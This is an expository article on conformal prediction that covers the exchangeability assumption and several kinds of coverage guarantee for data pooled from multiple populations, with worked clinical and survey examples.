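# Conformal prediction across several populations and the exchangeability assumption

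## How conformal prediction works with one population

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns the output of any predictive model into a set of answers that contains the true one with a probability the user chooses, such as 90%. The model can be a linear regression, a neural network or a doctor's rule of thumb. The method is distribution-free, which means that its guarantee does not require the data to follow a particular distribution, such as a bell curve. It does assume that the cases, old and new, are exchangeable, that is, that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Independent cases from one population (a source of cases with its own distribution) are exchangeable. Cases pooled from several hospitals, schools or surveys often are not, and much research looks for weaker assumptions that still support the guarantee. This research builds on the method for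 a single population.

Suppose a clinic has a model that predicts systolic blood pressure from a patient's age, weight and medical history, and that for a new patient the model gives 132 mmHg. The doctor wants to know how far off that number may be. What she would like is an interval that is right 90% of the time, whether or not the model is any good. In general terms, each case has features X (the age, weight and history) and an answer Y (the pressure). A prediction set C(X) is the set of answers that the method reports for a new case; when the answer is a number, it is usually an interval. Its coverage is the probability that it contains the true answer, and the aim is

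P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α for the new case,

where α is the error rate the user will tolerate and 1 − α is the target. For 90% coverage, α = 0.1.

A prediction interval based on a model's errors on its own training patients is typically too short for the next patient. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* that models overfit, so their errors are typically smaller on training cases than on unseen ones. In the extreme, a model that memorises its training patients makes no errors on them, and the interval has zero width.

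### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The simplest cure is to keep some patients away from the model until it is finished. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out the resulting procedure, split conformal prediction, in a form that works for any model:

1. Fit the model on one part of the data, and do not touch it again.
2. Take the other part, the calibration data: n labelled cases that played no role in the fitting. Give each a nonconformity score, a number that measures how badly the case fits the model's prediction, larger meaning worse. The absolute error is the usual choice for numerical answers.
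3. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. The brackets mean "round up".
4. For a new case, report every answer whose score would be no higher than the threshold.

With the absolute error as the score, step 4 gives the model's prediction plus or minus the threshold.

Suppose the clinic has nine calibration patients, and the model's errors on them, in mmHg, are 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 14 and 19. With α = 0.1, the rank is ⌈0.9 × 10⌉ = 9, so the threshold is the ninth smallest score, 19. The new patient's predicted pressure is 132, so the interval is 113 to 151. It includes a pressure of 150, which would have a score of 18, but not 152, which would have a score of 20.

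If the clinic adds ten more patients, with errors of 1, 4, 7, 10, 12, 13, 15, 16, 18 and 41, there are nineteen scores. The rank is ⌈0.9 × 20⌉ = 18, and the eighteenth smallest score is again 19. The interval stays the same despite the error of 41, because the second-largest error now sets the width, rather than the largest as it did with nine patients.

### The "+1" and the placeholder score

The n + 1 in step 3 matters in small samples. With ten calibration cases, a threshold at the ninth smallest score covers 90% of them, but it covers a new case only 9 times in 11, or 82%, because the new case's score is equally likely to land in any of eleven places in the ranking. The corrected rank is ⌈0.9 × 11⌉ = 10, so the threshold is the largest of the ten scores, which covers a new case 10 times in 11, or 91%.

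Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, write the same correction in another way. They add a score of infinity to the calibration scores, in place of the new case's unknown score, and take the ordinary 1 − α quantile of the longer list. (The 1 − α quantile is the smallest value with at least a share 1 − α of the list at or below it.) Using infinity doesn't change whether the new case's true score lies above the quantile, because raising a score that is already above the quantile leaves the quantile where it was.

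The placeholder also makes the interval the whole number line when there are too few calibration cases. With eight calibration scores, the longer list has nine entries, and its 90% quantile is entry ⌈0.9 × 9⌉ = 9, which is the infinite one. The resulting interval is uninformative but correct, since even using the largest of the eight scores as the threshold would cover a new case only 8 times in 9, or 89%. The threshold is finite when n ≥ 1/α − 1, so a finite 90% interval needs at least 9 calibration cases, a 95% interval 19, and a 99% interval 99.

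When the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases and no two scores are equal, the coverage lies between two limits:

1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The lower limit is the original result of Vladimir Vovk and his colleagues, and it holds with or without ties. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, added the upper one, which rules out the cheap way of reaching 90%, namely reporting sets that are much larger than they need to be. Ties can push the coverage above the upper limit; a random rule for breaking them brings it back. Without ties the coverage is in fact known exactly: it is the rank from step 3 divided by n + 1. For a 90% target this gives:

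| Calibration cases | Threshold | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | infinite | 100% |
| 9 | largest score | 90% |
| 18 | largest score | 94.7% |
| 19 | 18th smallest of 19 | 90% |
| 100 | 91st smallest of 100 | 90.1% |
| 500 | 451st smallest of 500 | 90.02% |

The jump between 18 and 19 cases comes purely from rounding, and it fades as n grows.

### What a poor model does to the set

This coverage guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the model, unlike the guarantee for classical parametric intervals. A parametric interval for a linear regression adds a margin to the prediction using a formula that is correct if the true relationship is linear and the errors are normal with constant spread. Otherwise, there is no general guarantee. Lei and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulations with a 90% target, averaging over 50 repetitions. With 100 cases, ten features and data that met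 every classical assumption, the parametric intervals covered 90.0% of new cases with an average length of 3.48, and the split conformal intervals covered 90.5% with an average length of 3.84. The conformal intervals were about a tenth longer but relied on weaker assumptions.

Lei and colleagues then made the true relationship curved and the errors heavy-tailed, while still fitting a straight line. The parametric intervals had 93.3% coverage and a length of 8.71, compared with 89.8% and 7.38 for split conformal prediction. The parametric intervals covered more than they needed to here, but in a harder simulation, with 500 cases, 490 features and errors of uneven spread, they covered only 85.2%.

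A bad model makes the prediction intervals wider. In the simulation with 490 features and well-behaved errors, an ordinary linear regression fits very badly, while a ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, fits well. Full conformal prediction, a variant that needs no separate calibration data, covered the true value 90.3% of the time with either model, but its intervals had an average length of 8.05 with the ordinary regression and 3.35 with the ridge regression. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that if the score is pure noise, the prediction set is a random selection of answers, just large enough to contain the true one as often as required. Such a set still meets the coverage guarantee but is useless.

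The choice of score therefore deserves more thought than the coverage does. The absolute error gives every patient an interval of the same width, which is a poor fit if blood pressure is harder to predict in the old than in the young. One remedy is to divide each error by an estimate of the spread for patients of that kind, made from the training data. If the threshold for these scaled scores is 1.8, a patient with an estimated spread of 6 mmHg gets an interval of ±10.8 mmHg, and one with a spread of 12 mmHg gets ±21.6 mmHg. For classification, where the answer is one of several categories, a common score is one minus the probability that the model gives to the category. The prediction set then contains every category whose probability is high enough.

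### Full conformal prediction, the jackknife+ and the origins of the method

When the data are split, the patients in the calibration part do not help to fit the model, and the patients in the training part do not help to set the threshold. Full conformal prediction avoids the split by trying every possible answer for the new case. For each answer, it adds the case to the data with that answer, refits the model, and keeps the answer if the new case's score is not too high among all n + 1 scores. The fitting procedure has to ignore the order of the cases. The intervals are usually somewhat shorter than after a split, but in the ridge simulation full conformal prediction took about a thousand times as long as the split version.

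The jackknife+, by Barber and colleagues, lies in between. It fits the model n times, leaving out one case each time, and builds the interval from the n errors on the left-out cases and the n slightly different predictions for the new case. Its coverage is only guaranteed to be at least 1 − 2α, or 80% for a 90% target. Barber and colleagues construct an example showing that the factor of 2 cannot be removed without further assumptions, but in practice coverage is usually close to 1 − α.

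Trying out answers is the older idea, and the method came out of Royal Holloway, University of London, in the 1990s. In his 1996 inaugural lecture there, republished in *Machine Learning* (Gammerman, 2025), Gammerman announced "transductive learning" as a promising new direction. Transduction means reasoning from particular cases to a particular case, without a general rule in between. The first paper followed in 1998, and Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik later posted it online as *Learning by Transduction* (2013). It concerns support vector machines, classifiers whose boundary between two classes depends on only a few of the training cases, the support vectors. The algorithm labels the new case first one way and then the other, and fits the machine each time. Suppose that under one label the new case is a support vector, and that only 5% of all the cases are. If the cases are independent draws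 from one distribution, that is a one-in-twenty coincidence, so the algorithm predicts the other label with 95% confidence.

In a test on telling handwritten 2s from 7s, with 800 training examples and 100 test examples, this method made 5 errors and the standard machine made 1. Gammerman and colleagues therefore proposed keeping the standard machine's prediction and attaching the new measure of confidence to it. Modern conformal prediction does much the same with any model. Harris Papadopoulos and others in the same group introduced split conformal prediction in a 2002 paper. The first book on conformal prediction, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* by Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer, followed in 2005. Angelopoulos and colleagues trace some of the underlying ideas to Samuel Wilks's work on tolerance regions in the 1940s.

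### An average over cases and over calibration samples

The 90% coverage is an average over new cases, so it is not guaranteed for any one patient or kind of patient. If the clinic sees equal numbers of young and old patients, an interval of ±19 for everybody could cover 98% of the young and 82% of the old and still meet the guarantee. Stronger kinds of coverage exist, but Lei and colleagues note that no interval of finite length can reach the target for every value of the features unless the model and the data meet further conditions.

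It is also an average over the calibration samples the clinic might have drawn. The clinic has only one sample, which may by chance give a threshold that is too low. With nine calibration cases, the threshold is the largest of nine scores. It covers less than 80% of future patients exactly when all nine scores fall among the lowest 80% of scores in the population. For independent cases without ties, the chance of that is 0.8⁹, or about 13%. So among clinics that followed the procedure correctly with nine patients, roughly one in seven or eight would have intervals that miss more than a fifth of the time. Other clinics would cover more than 90%, which keeps the average from falling below 90%.

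More calibration data shrinks this variation. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for independent cases without ties, the coverage from a given calibration sample follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution on numbers between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of about √(α(1 − α)/(n + 2)). For a 90% target, that is 9 percentage points with nine cases, 3 points with a hundred and 1.3 points with 500. A clinic that wants a high probability of at least 90% coverage from its own sample can run the same procedure with a slightly smaller α. Full conformal prediction and the jackknife+ offer no such assurance. Without further assumptions, their coverage from one particular sample can be arbitrarily low, according to *PRESCCO* (2026), a paper on prediction intervals for patients.

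## What exchangeability means and where the proof uses it

The clinic's 90% rests on the assumption that its patients are exchangeable. Formally, Angelopoulos and colleagues call a list of cases Z₁, …, Zₙ exchangeable if, for every permutation σ of the numbers 1 to n,

(Z₁, …, Zₙ) and (Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(n)) have the same distribution.

If each case is a yes or a no, exchangeability requires "yes, no, no", "no, yes, no" and "no, no, yes" to be equally probable. The assumption also covers the new case, so a clinic with 100 calibration patients is making an assumption about 101 people, the last of whom it has not yet measured.

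### Exchangeable is not the same as independent

The more familiar assumption is that cases are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d., meaning that every case comes from the same distribution and knowing some cases doesn't change the probabilities for the others. I.i.d. cases are exchangeable, because the probability of a list of them is a product of individual probabilities, which is the same in any order. But exchangeable cases need not be independent. Suppose an urn contains two red marbles and two blue ones, and someone draws two without putting the first back. Red then blue has probability 2/4 × 2/3 = 1/3, and so has blue then red, so the draws are exchangeable. They are not independent, because after a red marble the chance of another red falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Similarly, if a clinic picks its calibration patients and its new patient at random from a register, never choosing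 the same person twice, the patients are exchangeable but not independent.

Independent cases can also fail to be exchangeable. Suppose the first patient comes from a hospital where 10% of patients have high blood pressure, and the second is drawn independently from one where 40% do. Then "no, yes" has probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and "yes, no" has probability 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06.

Suppose instead that a coin toss picks one of these hospitals and both patients come from it. Each of the two orders has probability (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.4)/2 = 0.165, so the patients are exchangeable, but they are still dependent. If the first patient has high blood pressure, the coin is more likely to have picked the second hospital, and the chance that the next patient has it too rises from 25% to 34%.

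Bruno de Finetti, who began the statistical study of exchangeability in 1929, proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence of yes-or-no cases is a mixture of this kind, behaving as if chance first picked a distribution and then drew all the cases independently from it. Later authors extended the theorem to nearly every kind of data. It can fail for finite lists such as the marbles from the urn, because the marbles are negatively correlated and cases in an infinite exchangeable sequence never are. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed in 1980 that a finite list is still close to a mixture if it is the beginning of a much longer exchangeable one. In such a mixture, chance picks one distribution for the whole list, whereas in data pooled from several hospitals, each case keeps the distribution of its own hospital.

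### The proof in five steps

Write S₁, …, Sₙ for the calibration scores, Sₙ₊₁ for the score that the new case has with its true answer, and k for ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, the rank that sets the threshold. Leaving ties aside, the proof, which Tibshirani and colleagues give in a few lines, runs as follows:

1. The score treats all n + 1 cases alike. Reordering the cases reorders their scores in the same way and changes nothing else.
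2. The cases are exchangeable. By step 1, so are the scores.
3. Exactly one of the n + 1 scores holds any given rank. Since the scores are exchangeable, every case has the same chance of holding it, so the new case holds it with probability 1/(n + 1).
4. The new score is therefore among the k smallest with probability k/(n + 1). This is at least 1 − α, because k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up.
5. The new score is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores exactly when it is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score, since both mean that at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below it. In that event the prediction set contains the true answer.

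(There is a second proof, which fixes the unordered scores and asks which of them belongs to the new case; it is the one that generalises to weighted cases.)

None of these steps uses independence. This matters most for full conformal prediction, where every score depends on all the cases through the fitted model, so the scores are dependent even when the cases are i.i.d. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) gives an extreme example. It starts with an even number of i.i.d. numbers and gives each a score of 1 if it is at or above the median of the others and 0 if not. Exactly half the scores are then 1, so any score can be worked out from the rest. The scores are still exchangeable, so a rank argument applies to them.

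### What goes wrong without each premise

Step 1 fails when the model was fitted to the calibration cases but not to the new case, because overfitting then tends to give the new case's score a high rank. Split and full conformal prediction both avoid this. In the full version, the proof uses only the fit that includes the new case with its true answer.

A program can easily break the symmetry by accident. Full conformal prediction cannot try infinitely many answers, so programs usually try a grid, such as whole numbers of mmHg. The new case then always enters the fit with a whole number, while the calibration cases enter with whatever values they have. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that this generally works well in practice but that the guarantee no longer follows. Rounding the answers of all the cases restores the guarantee. An algorithm that gives more weight to recent cases also breaks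 the symmetry. An algorithm that uses random numbers, such as stochastic gradient descent, preserves it if the distribution of its results is the same for every order of the data.

In split conformal prediction, the training data in Step 1 can come from anywhere, even another country or decade, as long as the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable once the model is fixed. Training on one population and predicting for another may make the sets large, but it does not by itself reduce coverage. The coverage guarantee can fail when the calibration cases and the new case come from different populations.

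That breaks step 2, and without step 2 the rank of the new score can have any distribution. Coverage may then be too low, too high or, by luck, correct. To check exchangeability in a given application, it is enough to ask, for each calibration case, whether swapping it with the new case would change the joint distribution, because a series of such swaps can produce any reordering.

Step 3 can fail when scores are tied, because two cases can then share a rank. The lower limit still holds, since a new score equal to the threshold counts as covered.

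### Two populations and one threshold

Suppose that a model's errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 in both of two populations, with variance 1 in population A and variance 9 in population B, that is, N(0,1) and N(0,9). Errors in B are typically three times as large. The score is the absolute error, the target is 90%, and the calibration data are a large pool, half from A and half from B. The threshold q then solves

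½ [2Φ(q) − 1] + ½ [2Φ(q/3) − 1] = 0.9,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. The first bracket is the coverage in A, the second is the coverage in B, and the solution is q ≈ 3.85. This threshold covers practically every case in A and 80% of the cases in B. The table gives the result for other pools.

| Calibration data | Threshold | Coverage in A | Coverage in B |
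|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1.64 | 90% | 42% |
| nine tenths A, one tenth B | 1.93 | 95% | 48% |
| half A, half B | 3.85 | nearly 100% | 80% |
| B only | 4.93 | nearly 100% | 90% |

Whether the third row is a failure depends on where the new case comes from. If a fair coin decides the population of every case, including the new one, the cases are independent draws from one mixture, so they are exchangeable and 90% coverage is correct. If the new case is certain to come from B, swapping it with a calibration case from A changes the joint distribution, and coverage is 80%. As B's share of new cases rises from 50% to 100%, coverage falls by two percentage points for every ten-point increase, so it is 84% when 80% of new cases come from B.

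A million calibration cases would give a more precise estimate of the 3.85 threshold, but that threshold would still cover only 80% of B. Pooling also makes the intervals longer on average. If the user calibrates A and B separately, both reach 90% coverage, and the average threshold over equal numbers of new cases is about 3.29 rather than 3.85. But separate calibration requires labelled cases from each population, and often there are few or none.

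Wieczorek (2023), in *Design-based conformal prediction*, measured the effect of such a mismatch on a file of 6,153 California schools and their scores on a state performance index. He drew 1,000 samples of 200 schools and built 80% intervals for the index from each. The ranges that follow are 95% confidence intervals for average coverage over the whole file. When every school had the same chance of selection, coverage was between 80.0% and 80.7%. When a school's chance was proportional to its enrolment and the calculation ignored this, coverage fell to between 75.9% and 76.7%. When the same mistake was made in predicting enrolment itself, coverage rose to between 93.4% and 93.7%, because a sample with too many large schools makes the threshold too high. In an experiment by Tibshirani and colleagues on airfoil noise, coverage fell from 90.2% to 82.2% when the test cases had a different mix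 of features.

### Many readings from few patients

Pooling can fail even when all the shares are right. Suppose the clinic has 100 calibration readings, 20 from each of five patients, and wants a 90% interval for a sixth patient. All six patients are drawn at random from the same register. In the extreme case, the model makes the same error on every reading from a given patient, so the 100 scores are five different values, each repeated 20 times. The threshold is the 91st smallest score, which belongs to the patient with the largest error. The new patient's error is equally likely to have any rank among the six, so it exceeds the threshold one time in six. Coverage is therefore 83%, while the formula for 100 exchangeable cases gives just over 90%.

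Here each reading, old or new, has the same distribution when taken by itself, but the swap test still fails. If the new patient's reading changes places with one of the first patient's, the first patient's 20 readings no longer agree. In this report's terms, each patient is a small population of readings. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, make the general point that a reading from a new patient is not exchangeable with the readings of any single earlier patient, or with the pooled readings if some patient contributed more than one. For another reading from a patient already in the data, that patient's own readings are a valid calibration set, provided they are independent draws from one distribution.

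In the example, the coverage would still be 83% with 2,000 readings per patient, because the information comes from only five patients. No threshold from these data can guarantee 90%, which takes at least nine exchangeable scores, so the clinic would do better to recruit four more patients than to take another thousand readings. The coverage also varies more from one calibration sample to the next, with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points for five patients, compared with 3 points for a hundred independent cases.

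Readings from one patient usually differ, which makes the loss smaller. Wieczorek also drew clustered samples by taking all the schools in 24 randomly chosen districts, about 200 schools on average. When the analysis ignored the clustering and targeted 80% coverage, the confidence interval for average coverage was 79.1% to 81.1%, which shows no clear loss on average. But this interval is about three times as wide as the one for simple random samples, although both come from 1,000 repetitions. Coverage therefore varied about three times as much between clustered samples, partly because districts differ greatly in size. So a single clustered sample is more likely to give a poor threshold than a simple random sample with the same number of schools.

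In practice, collecting more data affects the two failures differently. If a population makes up a different share of the test cases than of the data, the error persists however much data the user collects. If cases within a population resemble each other, the error shrinks as the number of populations grows, but not as each population contributes more cases. A prediction for a new hospital based on data from four others can have both problems.

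### What a test of exchangeability can show

Each candidate answer gives the new case a score. The share of the n + 1 scores that are at least as large as this one is a p-value for the hypothesis that the new case, with that answer, is exchangeable with the others. If the hypothesis is true, the p-value is 0.1 or less at most 10% of the time. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the prediction set consists of exactly those answers whose p-value is above α. In the clinic's first example, with nine patients, a pressure of 150 has a score of 18. Two of the ten scores are at least that large, the 18 itself and the 19, so the p-value is 0.2 and 150 stays in the set. For 152 the p-value is 0.1, so it drops out.

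A permutation test applies the same reasoning to data already collected. Suppose the absolute errors of three patients from one hospital are 0.4, 0.7 and 1.3, and those of three patients from another are 2.1, 3.0 and 4.2. The means differ by 2.3. If all six cases are exchangeable, the 20 ways to split the six errors into two labelled groups of three are equally likely. Only two of them, the actual split and the one with the hospitals swapped, give an absolute difference of 2.3 or more, so the p-value is 2/20 = 0.1. The test therefore does not reject exchangeability at the usual 5% level, although the groups do not overlap. With four patients in each group and no overlap, the p-value would be 2/70, or about 0.03.

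So a test may fail to reject exchangeability because there are few data, or because it compares the wrong feature of the data. In the example of A and B, the signed errors have mean 0 in both populations. With equal numbers from each, a test that compares mean signed errors would reject hardly more often than its false-alarm rate, even with thousands of cases. A test that compares mean absolute errors would soon detect the difference. The user has to guess in advance what kind of departure from exchangeability to test for.

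When cases arrive one by one, the user can test exchangeability as they come. Vovk describes a way to do this by betting. Each new case gets a p-value from the rank of its score among the scores so far, with ties broken at random. If the cases are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets against this pattern at fair odds. One possible bet multiplies the capital by 0.5/√p, which is 5 for a p-value of 0.01 and 0.5 for a p-value of 1, and averages 1 if the p-values are evenly spread. By Ville's inequality, if the cases are exchangeable, the probability that the capital ever reaches c is at most 1/c. If the user raises an alarm when the capital reaches 100, the chance of ever raising a false one is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts.

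Vovk applied a more elaborate bet to 9,298 images of handwritten digits in their original order. The capital grew to 4.71 × 10¹⁸, overwhelming evidence against exchangeability. After a random shuffle of the same images, it ended at 0.0142. In a data set of 740 absences from work at a Brazilian courier company, the capital reached 100.5, but the bets gave no evidence against exchangeability until about the 650th absence. Vovk adopts a scale on which a final capital below 1 supports exchangeability. That seems too generous for a single test, since a low capital at the 600th absence would have meant only that these bets had not yet detected the departure from exchangeability.

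Warnings are delayed further in long runs, because the capital keeps shrinking while the cases are exchangeable and must recover those losses after a change. Other procedures in effect restart the bet as they go, but they give a weaker guarantee, that the average wait until the first false alarm is at least c cases. More recent work on such bets, including *Betting on Moments* (2026), aims to raise a justified warning as early as possible. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) concerns models that adapt while in use and also supply the scores for their own monitoring. Such a model may score early and late cases by different rules, so the scores can stop being exchangeable even if the cases still are.

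Shuffling makes any data set exchangeable, as *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) points out, so good coverage on shuffled data such as the digits can be misleading. If a researcher pools records from several hospitals and splits them at random into a calibration part and a test part, measured coverage will be close to 90% on average, even if the method would fail at a new hospital, and even if readings from the same patient are in both parts. Wieczorek found several papers that use a large US survey of medical expenditure as a benchmark and split its records at random. They do not report allowing for the survey's design, which over-samples some groups and draws people in clusters. In his own small analysis, allowing for the design shortened the average 99% interval for a person's yearly use of health care from about 254 visits and days of care to about 207.

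No test can confirm exchangeability for a case that nobody has seen. Suppose all the calibration data come from A and pass every test, but the next patient comes from B. Nothing in the data from A shows this, and the patient's score doesn't exist until somebody measures the answer. Even then, a single case from B has a 42% chance of scoring below A's 90% threshold of 1.64 and looking ordinary. The reason to assume exchangeability therefore has to come from how the cases arise, for instance from a survey office drawing both its sample and the new case at random from the same list.

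## What coverage can mean when there are several populations

Coverage is an average, so with several populations a user who wants 90% has to decide which cases to average over. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives the example of a method that errs for 10% of men and 0% of women, and remarks that both groups could be unhappy with calling its error rate 5%. The men get lower coverage than the stated 95%, and the women probably get larger prediction sets than they need.

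As a more extreme case, suppose ten hospitals treat equal numbers of patients, and two procedures each cover 90% of all patients. The even procedure misses each patient with probability 10%, whatever the hospital. The uneven procedure covers everyone at nine hospitals and no one at the tenth. Some guarantees in the literature hold for both procedures, and others hold for only one.

### Six guarantees

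The miss rate M_k is the probability that the prediction set for a case from population k does not contain that case's answer.

Mixture coverage is the most familiar guarantee. The user states the share w_k that each population will have among the new cases and requires Σ w_k M_k ≤ α. Conformal prediction on pooled data provides this guarantee if the pool is a random sample from the same mixture. With equal shares, both procedures have an average miss rate of 10%, so both meet the requirement. If half of the new patients come from the tenth hospital, the uneven procedure's coverage falls to 50%.

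New-population coverage concerns a case from a population that is absent from the data, such as an eleventh hospital. It treats populations as random draws from some larger collection. The prediction set must contain the answer for one case from a newly drawn population with probability at least 1 − α. This probability includes the draw of the population, so both procedures meet the requirement if one hospital in ten is of the kind that the uneven procedure never covers. The next section gives algorithms for this guarantee.

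Within-population coverage requires M_k ≤ α for every population on a known list. The method is given the new case's population and can use a different threshold for each one. Of the even and uneven procedures, only the even one meets this requirement.

Uniform coverage requires the same inequalities to hold, but the method has to produce one prediction set without knowing which population the case comes from. Yang and Jin (2026), in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, have in mind a patient's record that arrives without the hospital's name, or a group label that the law protects. In the example of populations A and B, the separate thresholds average 3.29, but a single threshold has to be B's own, 4.93, which makes the average interval about 50% longer. Yang and Jin add that when two populations' typical answers lie in different regions, the single set may have to include both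 regions and be longer than either population's own set.

*Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) defines (α, δ)-coverage for a whole new population, which requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sets cover at least a share 1 − α of the cases observed in that population. The definition allows any dependence between cases within a population. With α = δ = 0.1, the uneven procedure passes because nine hospitals in ten have complete coverage. The even procedure fails because, if a new hospital has 100 patients and the misses are independent, it covers at least 90 of them with probability only 58%. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.05, the uneven procedure fails and the even one passes, since the even one covers at least 85 of the 100 with probability 96%. δ therefore sets the share of populations in which coverage may fall below 1 − α, however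 far below, so δ = 0.1 permits a method to miss every case in one hospital in ten.

Second-moment coverage penalises uneven miss rates directly. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, define it for repeated measurements, where each population is one individual with fixed features x and several measured answers. Let D be all the training and calibration data, and let

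α_D(x) = P(Y ∉ C(X) | D, X = x)

be the miss rate for individuals with features x. Average coverage means E[α_D(X)] ≤ α. Second-moment coverage means

E[α_D(X)²] ≤ α².

If each hospital stands for one value of x, the even procedure has a second moment of 0.1² = 0.01, which equals the limit. The uneven procedure has a second moment of 0.9 × 0² + 0.1 × 1² = 0.1, ten times the limit. The second moment is the square of the average miss rate plus the variance, so a method with uneven miss rates can meet the limit only if its average miss rate is below 0.1. Second-moment coverage allows a miss rate of 100% in at most one population in a hundred, compared with one in ten under average coverage.

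This table collects the results, assuming new hospitals of 100 patients for (α, δ)-coverage.

| Guarantee | Even procedure | Uneven procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture coverage, equal shares | passes | passes |
| Mixture coverage, half the cases from the tenth hospital | passes | fails (50%) |
| New-population coverage | passes | passes |
| Within-population coverage | passes | fails |
| Uniform coverage | passes, if its sets do not depend on the hospital | fails |
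| (α, δ)-coverage, α = 0.1, δ = 0.1 | fails (58%) | passes (90%) |
| (α, δ)-coverage, α = 0.15, δ = 0.05 | passes (96%) | fails (90%) |
| Second-moment coverage | passes (0.01) | fails (0.1) |

A method can get second-moment coverage by raising its average coverage. A miss rate is never above 1, so its square is never larger than itself, and any method with 99% average coverage has a second moment of at most 0.01. Lee and colleagues reject this as impractical because it makes every set larger. Their own method uses pairs of measurements from the same individual. If an individual's miss rate is a, two independent measurements both fall outside the set with probability a². The method therefore takes the smaller score from each pair and sets the threshold at the 1 − α² quantile of these smaller scores, with the usual infinite score added. For a 90% target that is the 99% quantile, so a finite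 threshold requires at least 99 individuals with two or more measurements.

In simulations with an 80% target, where the limit on the second moment is 0.04, the extra interval width needed to meet the limit depended on the score. Lee and colleagues made the answers much more variable for some individuals than for others. With the plain absolute error as the score, a method for average coverage missed 20% of cases and had a second moment of 0.111. The second-moment method reduced this to 0.041, equal to the limit within simulation error, but only by using much wider intervals, which halved the average miss rate to 10%. When they divided each error by an estimate of the spread, the two methods had second moments of 0.041 and 0.039 and similar widths, because this score had already removed most of the unevenness.

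### Which guarantees imply which

Uniform coverage implies within-population coverage, since a method that is given the population can ignore that information. Either one implies mixture coverage for every set of shares, because if every population's miss rate is at most α, their weighted average is too. Yang and Jin use this argument to show that uniform coverage protects against any change in the proportions of the populations. Conversely, a single set with mixture coverage for every possible set of shares has uniform coverage, because the possible mixtures include those that put all their weight on one population.

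Mixture coverage for one set of shares gives a much weaker guarantee, only that M_k ≤ α/w_k. For a population that supplies half of the cases, this limits miscoverage to 20%, and the pooled threshold for A and B almost reached that limit, with 80% coverage in B. For a population that supplies a tenth of the cases, the limit is 100%, which the tenth hospital reaches under the uneven procedure.

Guarantees for known populations imply nothing about a new one, because the new one may be unlike any of them. When the new population's cases are exchangeable, new-population coverage and (α, δ)-coverage each imply a version of the other. A method with (α, δ)-coverage covers a single new case with probability at least (1 − α)(1 − δ), or 81% when α = δ = 0.1. Conversely, by Markov's inequality, a method that misses a single new case with probability at most αδ has (α, δ)-coverage. For α = δ = 0.1, 99%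 new-population coverage is therefore enough, though usually more than necessary.

Second-moment coverage implies average coverage. It holds whenever the miss rate is at most α for every individual and every calibration sample. Within-population coverage does not imply second-moment coverage, because M_k is an average over calibration samples, while α_D(x) is the miss rate for the one sample the user has. If a method's thresholds vary a lot from sample to sample, it can average 10% misses in every population and still have a second moment above 0.01.

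### Separate calibration within each population

The simplest way to get within-population coverage is to calibrate each population separately. This is a case of Mondrian conformal prediction, a general method by Vovk and his colleagues that divides all possible cases into categories. All populations can share one model. For population k, the method applies the usual rule to that population's n_k calibration scores to get a threshold, which it uses for new cases from that population.

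The proof adds one step to the argument for a single population, which is to condition on which cases belong to population k. Swapping two of those cases doesn't change which cases belong, so they remain exchangeable, and the new case is equally likely to hold any rank among them. This argument doesn't depend on the populations' shares, so the guarantee holds even if a hospital's share of the calibration cases is very different from its share of the new cases.

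The categories can also depend on the answer. Vovk's example is a spam filter, where marking a genuine email as spam usually does more harm than letting spam through, so the user may want a different error rate for each kind. The method compares each candidate answer only with calibration cases that have that answer, so it does not need to know the new email's category in advance. But the categories must not overlap. A patient can be both over 65 and diabetic, and separate calibration cannot use both groups unless it splits patients into four categories. According to *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023), an early method for overlapping groups can be far too conservative, but newer methods based on quantile regression are practical. Quantile regression models a quantile as a function of the features.

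Small populations are the main difficulty. A population with fewer than nine calibration cases gets infinite 90% intervals. With somewhat more cases, the intervals are finite, but the threshold varies a lot from one calibration sample to another. By Vovk's binomial formula, the true miss rate in nine out of ten calibration samples is at most about 16% with 32 cases and at most about 12% with 355.

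Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, studied populations of these sizes in a Pew survey of 4,591 US adults. They predicted answers to a five-level question about the expected impact of AI, and divided the respondents into twelve groups by race and education. With one threshold for everybody and a 90% target, their best model had 90.5% coverage, but the gap between the best- and worst-covered groups averaged 13.5 percentage points over 100 random splits of the data. Calibrating each group separately raised the gap to 14.7 points and the average prediction set size from 3.24 to 3.28 of the five answers. Rafe and Das conclude that separate calibration does not reliably fix unequal coverage.

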